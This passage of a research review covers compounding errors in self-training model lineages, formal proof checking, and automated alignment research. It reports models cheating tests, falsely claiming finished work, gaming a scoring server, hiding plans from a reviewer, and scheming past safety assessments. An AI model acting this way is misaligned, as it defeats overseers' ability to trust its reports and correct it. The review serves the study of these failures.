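(2/9)(δ/*s*)⁴

of its previous size. If a ratio of one half is small enough, no more than 1.4% is left after one generation. A sampling error remains, but it does not build up. With a loose tolerance, progress is much slower, because the minimum number of generations needed to remove a given share of the original error grows with the square of δ/*s*.

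Stricter checking can also make results worse. When a developer updates only some of a model's weights, errors in the frozen weights affect which answers pass, and a very strict verifier leaves too few answers to average out the resulting noise. Sheen and Zhou saw a similar effect with real data, in a task that involved predicting how people would rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Test error was lowest at an intermediate tolerance, whether they updated all the weights or only half. Noise in people's ratings may explain part of this.

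### Verifiers with narrow knowledge

A verifier can also be accurate on familiar cases but wrong on others because its data is too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that cannot share their records, so each checks synthetic data against its own. A hospital that treats mostly heart patients might reject a correct description of a rare drug interaction because nothing in its records resembles it.

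A lineage can avoid runaway collapse by adding each generation's data to the original data. Qiao and colleagues proved that, in a simple statistical model, this protection fails if a verifier always selects the outputs closest to a fixed target. The variety of the data then shrinks towards zero over successive rounds, even though the original data remains in the pool.

They also trained image generators for ten rounds, with real reference images split very unevenly among ten parties. In each round, a selection method kept a quarter of the generated images. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance after the last round for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain photographs of animals and vehicles, and CelebA, which contains faces.

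| How the images were selected | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average real image | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the spread of real images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters of generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Best match to references from all ten parties | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On the two varied collections, both methods that relied on a skewed set of real images did worse than random selection. The clustering method, which uses no real images, did slightly better than random. On faces, which are more alike, every method helped. Selection also reduced the damage when each party's references were representative.

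The best method combined information from all ten parties without exchanging their images. This suggests that a lineage may benefit more from several outside checks with different gaps than from one very strict check, although combining checks cannot fill a gap that they all share.

### A little human data in self-training

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* makes it possible to compare self-training loops with different access to outside data. Its system, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's challenger and solver but adds human "anchor" examples. The challenger is given up to five anchors before it writes a question, and the solver trains on them alongside the generated questions. The anchors are a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

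The researchers compared R-Few with R-Zero and two other loops, Absolute Zero and SPICE. Absolute Zero generates its own programming tasks and runs Python to check the answers. SPICE writes questions about documents and takes the correct answers from the text. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Training | Link to the outside | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
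|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Running code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Absolute Zero has the most independent check but scores below R-Zero, which has none. This is probably because running code can reliably check only programming, while documents and human examples cover many subjects. A check's breadth may therefore matter as much as its strictness. The loops also differ in other ways, and the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from an earlier paper, so a gap of a point or two means little.

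The anchors also kept the questions varied. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps, then recovered only because the questions had become extremely long. R-Few's questions stayed about the same in length and just as varied.

R-Few still uses majority votes as the answers to its generated questions, so the human examples check only a small part of what the solver learns. Its higher scores may come from better questions rather than fewer false labels. Either way, a few thousand human examples were enough to improve a loop that otherwise trained only on its own outputs.

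### An error in a very long proof

Mathematics offers an example of an outside check on a long chain of work. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof of their classification runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). These mathematicians relied on one another's results, much as a successor model relies on its supervisor's labels, and the main check was other mathematicians reading the articles.

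Axiom, an AI company, had dozens of AI agents rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof written for people skips steps that seem obvious, but Lean requires every step to be written out. Lean's built-in proof checker, called the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

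Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report that the formalization exposed a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key theorem in the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The faulty argument dates from 1986, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report. It relied on a general claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom's team worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. Huxiu reports 34 major logical discrepancies in the published proofs.

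The flawed argument had therefore stood for about forty years. Because the theorem was true, using it would never have led to a contradiction, so only checking the reasoning could expose the mistake. An error like this in a model's reasoning can do harm later if a successor applies the same reasoning to a new case.

The case is also encouraging because the AI agents did not need to be trustworthy. Lean's kernel would reject an invalid step even if an agent had judged it valid, so a developer can get reliable proofs from unreliable models. But Lean could only reject the broken argument, and people and agents still had to find one that worked.

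### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. In a Lean community (2024) discussion of the classification of finite simple groups, one participant pointed out that an existing formal statement covered only half of the theorem, namely that every finite simple group is on a certain list. It left out the converse, that every group on the list is simple. Another participant added that someone should also show that the groups on the list are finite.

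If only the first half were proved, a serious mistake could go unnoticed. If someone accidentally defined the list to include all finite groups, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might find such a definition by accident or learn to look for one.

These concerns are practical now that models write so many proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code. The post describes Lean code as an important signal, but says that AI-written code needs further tests and that nobody has yet run them systematically on many of the papers, including OpenAI's. Lean has also had a soundness bug,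 a fault that can let it accept an invalid proof. A model trained for long enough against a checker with such a bug could learn to exploit it.

The gap is wider outside mathematics. A developer could prove in Lean that, under certain equations, the drug veltorin stays below a dangerous level in the blood. The proof would be just as valid if the equations ignored the effect of grapefruit juice. Somebody would have to take blood samples to find out whether the equations describe real patients.

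### Which claims have an outside check

Mathematical statements and many programs can be checked quickly and with little compute, so the checks can be used on millions of training examples. Claims about the physical world can often be checked reliably, but a trial in volunteers might take months and settle a single question. Historical claims may be checked against an archive, though it can be wrong or lack the relevant record. Whether a research plan is sensible or a summary is fair is mostly a matter of human judgement. Claims about a model's own motives are even harder to check, because no safe and reliable test exists yet.

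A check that is too expensive for training can still measure how many errors remain. By generation 5 of the example lineage with hidden errors, the internal checks could detect errors in just under 3% of answers, while the true rate was 7.3%. If experts investigated 500 randomly chosen answers, they would find about 36 errors, while the internal checks would find about 15. That difference would be enough to show that the internal checks were missing errors.

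Detecting the trend would take far more work because the total error rate rises only from 6.8% in generation 3 to 7.3% in generation 5. The experts would need to investigate roughly 25,000 answers from each generation to distinguish that rise from chance. A modest audit can therefore reveal hidden errors but is too small to show whether they are compounding.

### Whether honesty carries over

Because outside checks cover only some claims, it matters whether a model that learns to be accurate and honest on those claims is also accurate and honest on others. There is some evidence that accuracy carries over. Absolute Zero trained models only on programming tasks. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, from 58.0 to 62.5, but raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by only 1 point.

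The R-Few study also varied the subject of the human examples. Examples from a subject usually helped most with questions in that subject. Mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects, and there were strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. This suggests that checking mathematics may improve reasoning in other subjects but is a poor substitute for checking medical claims if the aim is to correct medical errors.

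None of these results concerns honesty, which could carry over quite differently. Training on checkable claims might teach a model to say what it believes, or to do so only when somebody could check the claim. The two kinds of model would do equally well on every checked claim, so more checks of the same kind could not distinguish them. A more capable model would also be better at recognising which claims nobody can check.

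Unpredictable checks reduce the incentive to lie, but only about claims that can be checked. Suppose a false report of success scores 1 point more than an honest admission of failure if nobody checks it, and *P* points less if somebody does. If the developer checks one report in 50 at random, honesty scores higher on average only if *P* is more than 49. No penalty is large enough to deter lies about claims that nobody can ever check, so honesty about those has to come from what the model learned elsewhere.

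A developer could test for this with claims that only look uncheckable. For example, the developer could secretly run the blood test on veltorin, then ask a model about the result in a setting where the model has reason to think nobody will ever know. The developer could compare these answers with those the model gives when it expects a check. If the model made more false statements when it expected no check, and the two sets of questions were equally hard, that would be good evidence of lying. A model that passed might still have suspected a test, and its honesty might not extend to claims that really can't be checked.

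## Safety research done by models on their successors

Developers increasingly use existing models to investigate whether the next model is safe, which is one of the hardest things to check from outside the lineage. If they wrongly conclude that it is safe, the error can affect later generations too, because they may use that model to judge its successor.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute analyse this chain. In their account, copies of Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. In each round, people hand over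 more of the research.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming, since a schemer could sabotage the research. They also set aside the case where researchers know that they have failed to make the next model safe. They worry that an assessment could wrongly find the next model safe even if nobody is trying to undermine it. If each assessment has a 2% chance of clearing a scheming model, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 18%. Once a scheming model is cleared, it helps to write later assessments, and the lineage is unlikely to correct itself.

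### Judgements that people get wrong

Some research tasks have clear criteria, so experts can agree on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Other tasks are "fuzzy": reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. The argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence.

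Safety assessments depend on such judgements because researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of internal activity and experiments on weaker models, and then have to decide what the results imply about the powerful model. Even an agent doing routine testing must choose which behaviours to look for and which results to report.

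Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in safety research to be harder to find when models do the research. Training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss, as described above. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents also produce far more work than people can read carefully, and later agents may use arguments that people cannot follow. If agents devise their own measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that optimises against it.

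Current models misreport their work. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These false reports were easy to catch because the tasks were impossible. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many errors would survive review in real safety research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

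### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Studies may share assumptions and methods, the agents that conduct them may share weights and training data, and the people who review them may share biases. Frontier models from different companies make many of the same errors when used as judges, so copies of one model probably have even more errors in common.

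Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the "persona selection model", a theory in which a language model acts out a character it learned in pretraining. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but made-up numbers show how much the shared assumption can matter.

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. A model that isn't scheming passes every study. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies test for the wrong signs and a scheming model passes them all. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each study half the time, independently of the others.

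The initial odds of scheming are 20 to 80, or 0.25. After the model passes *k* studies, they become

0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.1)

A developer who treats the studies as independent leaves out the possibility that the theory is wrong and calculates 0.25 × 0.5ᵏ. Converting the odds to probabilities gives:

| Studies passed | Risk of scheming if the studies were independent | Risk allowing for the shared assumption |
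|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After ten studies, the developer thinks the risk is about 1 in 4,000, but the actual risk is about 1 in 40 (2.5%). Ten more studies of the same kind would barely change it. Research on the theory itself would help much more. Reducing the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the risk after the original ten studies to about 0.3%.

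Methods for combining safety evidence can account for the shared assumption only if somebody notices it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies one such method to the argument that a model will not enable cyberattacks. The method uses the evidence for each lowest-level claim to assign a confidence to it, then works upwards to the main conclusion. It assumes that the lower claims together guarantee the claim above them, which may not always hold, according to the paper. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian networks, which can represent dependencies between pieces of evidence. In the example, a Bayesian network would give the right answer if it included the theory as a separate uncertain claim. If everyone took the theory for granted, the network would be as falsely reassuring as the calculation that treats the evidence as independent.

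A commenter on an online summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before the 2008 crash. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely loans were to default together. Each model was reasonable for that period, but they all failed together when prices fell.

Another commenter doubts that overconfidence will be the main problem. People who know that AI research contains hidden errors will give it less weight, so millions of AI-written papers might persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones. In that case, automation would mostly waste effort.

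Trusting each study less, as people do with sources they distrust, doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose readers assume that a scheming model would pass each study 80% of the time instead of 50%. After ten studies, they would put the risk of scheming at 2.6%, which is nearly right. After 20, they would put it at 0.3%, although it would still be 2.4%. To avoid overconfidence, they would have to limit the total weight they give to studies that share the assumption.

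### Why trial and error may not work

Science often corrects its mistakes even when individual scientists judge badly. For example, physicists abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot rely on this process, because a developer may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a misaligned model, which could by then have done catastrophic harm.

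Research on making models more capable is easier than safety research. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that researchers can measure capabilities by results such as revenue, and can try again after a failure.

Trial and error has nevertheless worked for safety so far. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often exploited flaws in coding tests and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Developers noticed such problems, and by late 2025 newer models did much better in automated audits. But the earlier models misbehaved openly and could do only limited damage. Bowkis and colleagues' premise applies to a model that can both hide its aims and do irreversible harm, and a developer may not know which generation will first be able to do both.

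### Agents that study weak-to-strong training

Anthropic has tested how well models do safety research when success is easy to measure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result mentioned earlier, in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from a model an eighth of its size. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, a type of task where OpenAI's student models had recovered little of the gap.

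The two human researchers had reached their 23% by tuning four existing methods. The agents took five days and cost about $18,000. They shared findings and code, and a remote server scored their predictions without showing them the correct answers.

The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They changed one prediction, submitted the full set again and checked whether the score rose. This revealed the correct answer to that question, and they used the trick on the questions they were least sure about.
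- They trained a model with many random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, then kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next model.
- On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer.
- On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked.

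None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified entries that used them, so the 97% doesn't come from any known cheating. That figure may still be somewhat too high, because the agents could choose among methods by testing them repeatedly on the same questions.

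The best method also worked on new kinds of tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one method, with a simple way of scoring answers, so this is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models, but the 97% result comes from two small models.

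The study somewhat supports the concern about correlated research. When the agents had no assigned starting points, they soon converged on a few similar ideas and made less progress. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction largely prevented this. A developer could easily take the same precaution in safety assessments, though agents with different starting points may still share assumptions that nobody thought to vary.

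### Ten measurable failures

The agents in Anthropic's second experiment tried to correct misbehaviour directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure at a time, such as deception, revealing private information or giving in to a user's false belief. The agents proposed ways to train small open-weight models, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. They could not train the small models on a stronger model's answers.

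Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the benchmarks.

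The agents made progress on all ten failures. They closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 82% for deception, but only 40% for claims that a source doesn't support, 39% for hiding uncertainty, and 26% for agreeing with users' false beliefs. Several kinds of falsehood therefore remained common, even though the agents could measure them directly.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

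To test whether the agents' methods worked only on the benchmarks they were optimising, the researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden ones. This is evidence that the training changed the models' behaviour more generally. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

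The researchers then used Petri, an automated auditing tool designed to provoke misbehaviour in multi-turn conversations. They had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit, but had not used Petri for any selection, so it was a more independent test. The trained models did better for almost every type of failure and conversation length, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These audits covered situations that a fixed list of questions would miss. But automated auditing relies on models to create the scenarios and judge the results, so it could still miss failures that those models don't recognise.

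Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks' format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. However, the monitor for cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, and models can be especially poor at recognising their own errors, so the true rate may be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

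### A weaker model that trains a stronger one

One part of the study comes close to the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. That version had received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with roughly 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

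The result shows that a model can substantially improve a stronger model's measured behaviour with very little data. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. Anthropic also notes that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a successor might well go through.

The ten failures are easier to study than scheming because researchers can provoke them safely, recognise them and measure whether they become rarer. A scheming model might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Rare failures are also hard to measure. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including a case.

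Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that people cannot easily check. The title of a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well. The experiments therefore support automating one part of safety research, but they don't test whether an agent can correctly judge what the combined evidence implies about its successor.

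### The case for handing over in small steps

The strongest reply to Bowkis and colleagues' concerns comes from Leike, who wrote before their paper appeared. He argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People should be able to follow its work because it would be in their own field. Models are also approaching this level gradually, which gives developers time to adjust their safeguards.

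For work that is hard to judge, Leike suggests finding parts that can be measured, such as the performance gap in weak-to-strong training. Where no measure exists, people could write marking criteria and refine them until they are hard to exploit. Models could also try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. He admits that his team worked on difficult fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress.

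Repeating experiments would help with random errors, such as a lucky seed, but not with a flaw in the theory shared by the ten studies, because every repetition would rely on that theory too. A reader of Leike's post makes a similar objection, that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models may make the same ones. The reader adds that all research involves small judgements, including in the code and the graphs, so people cannot isolate the doubtful parts and check only those.

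Less structured work provides some encouraging evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which people reviewed the agents' code and model outputs. The reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents had replaced their more marketable early claims with negative findings. Two projects are too few to establish a low error rate, and such review is better at finding misconduct than at exposing an assumption the reviewers share.

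Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also favours a gradual handover. It recommends that the models developers rely on fully be only slightly more capable than safety research requires, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Before that, developers could trust models with some tasks while people keep others, such as strategic decisions. The author hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation makes the next more aligned, wiser and more competent. This requires more than Christiano's basin, since well-meaning models could still manage the transition badly. The author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

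Small steps in capability reduce the total risk much only if the risk per step shrinks faster than the step itself. Suppose one large jump has a 10% chance of producing a disastrous undetected error. If the risk is proportional to the size of the jump, ten steps of a tenth the size carry a 1% risk each, and the total is still nearly 10%. If the risk falls with the square of the size, each small step carries a 0.1% risk and the total is about 1%. The risk may fall this quickly if the evidence from one model applies closely to the next.

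Earlier safety research can become unreliable suddenly, even when capabilities grow smoothly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training. Every earlier study that assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at once. Developers should therefore recheck the main assumptions at each step, as well as repeat the tests.

Another approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. For instance, two AI systems might debate whether a study is flawed until a person has to settle only one narrow point. Bowkis and colleagues agree this could help, but some parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated.

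Carlsmith suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) starting with experimental work that people can check, and using it to improve their ability to evaluate the rest. Anthropic's experiments make the first half of this plan look realistic. The second half depends on whether models that do well on research people can check also tend to do well on research people cannot check.

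Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to find out. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so the researchers would know the right conclusion. They could also have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use its own agents to look for them.

Planting errors in real research before it is reviewed could give a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain afterward. If reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors and also find 45 genuine ones, there were probably about 50 genuine errors, of which five remain. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If training has taught the agents to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, the genuine ones will be harder to find and more than five will remain.
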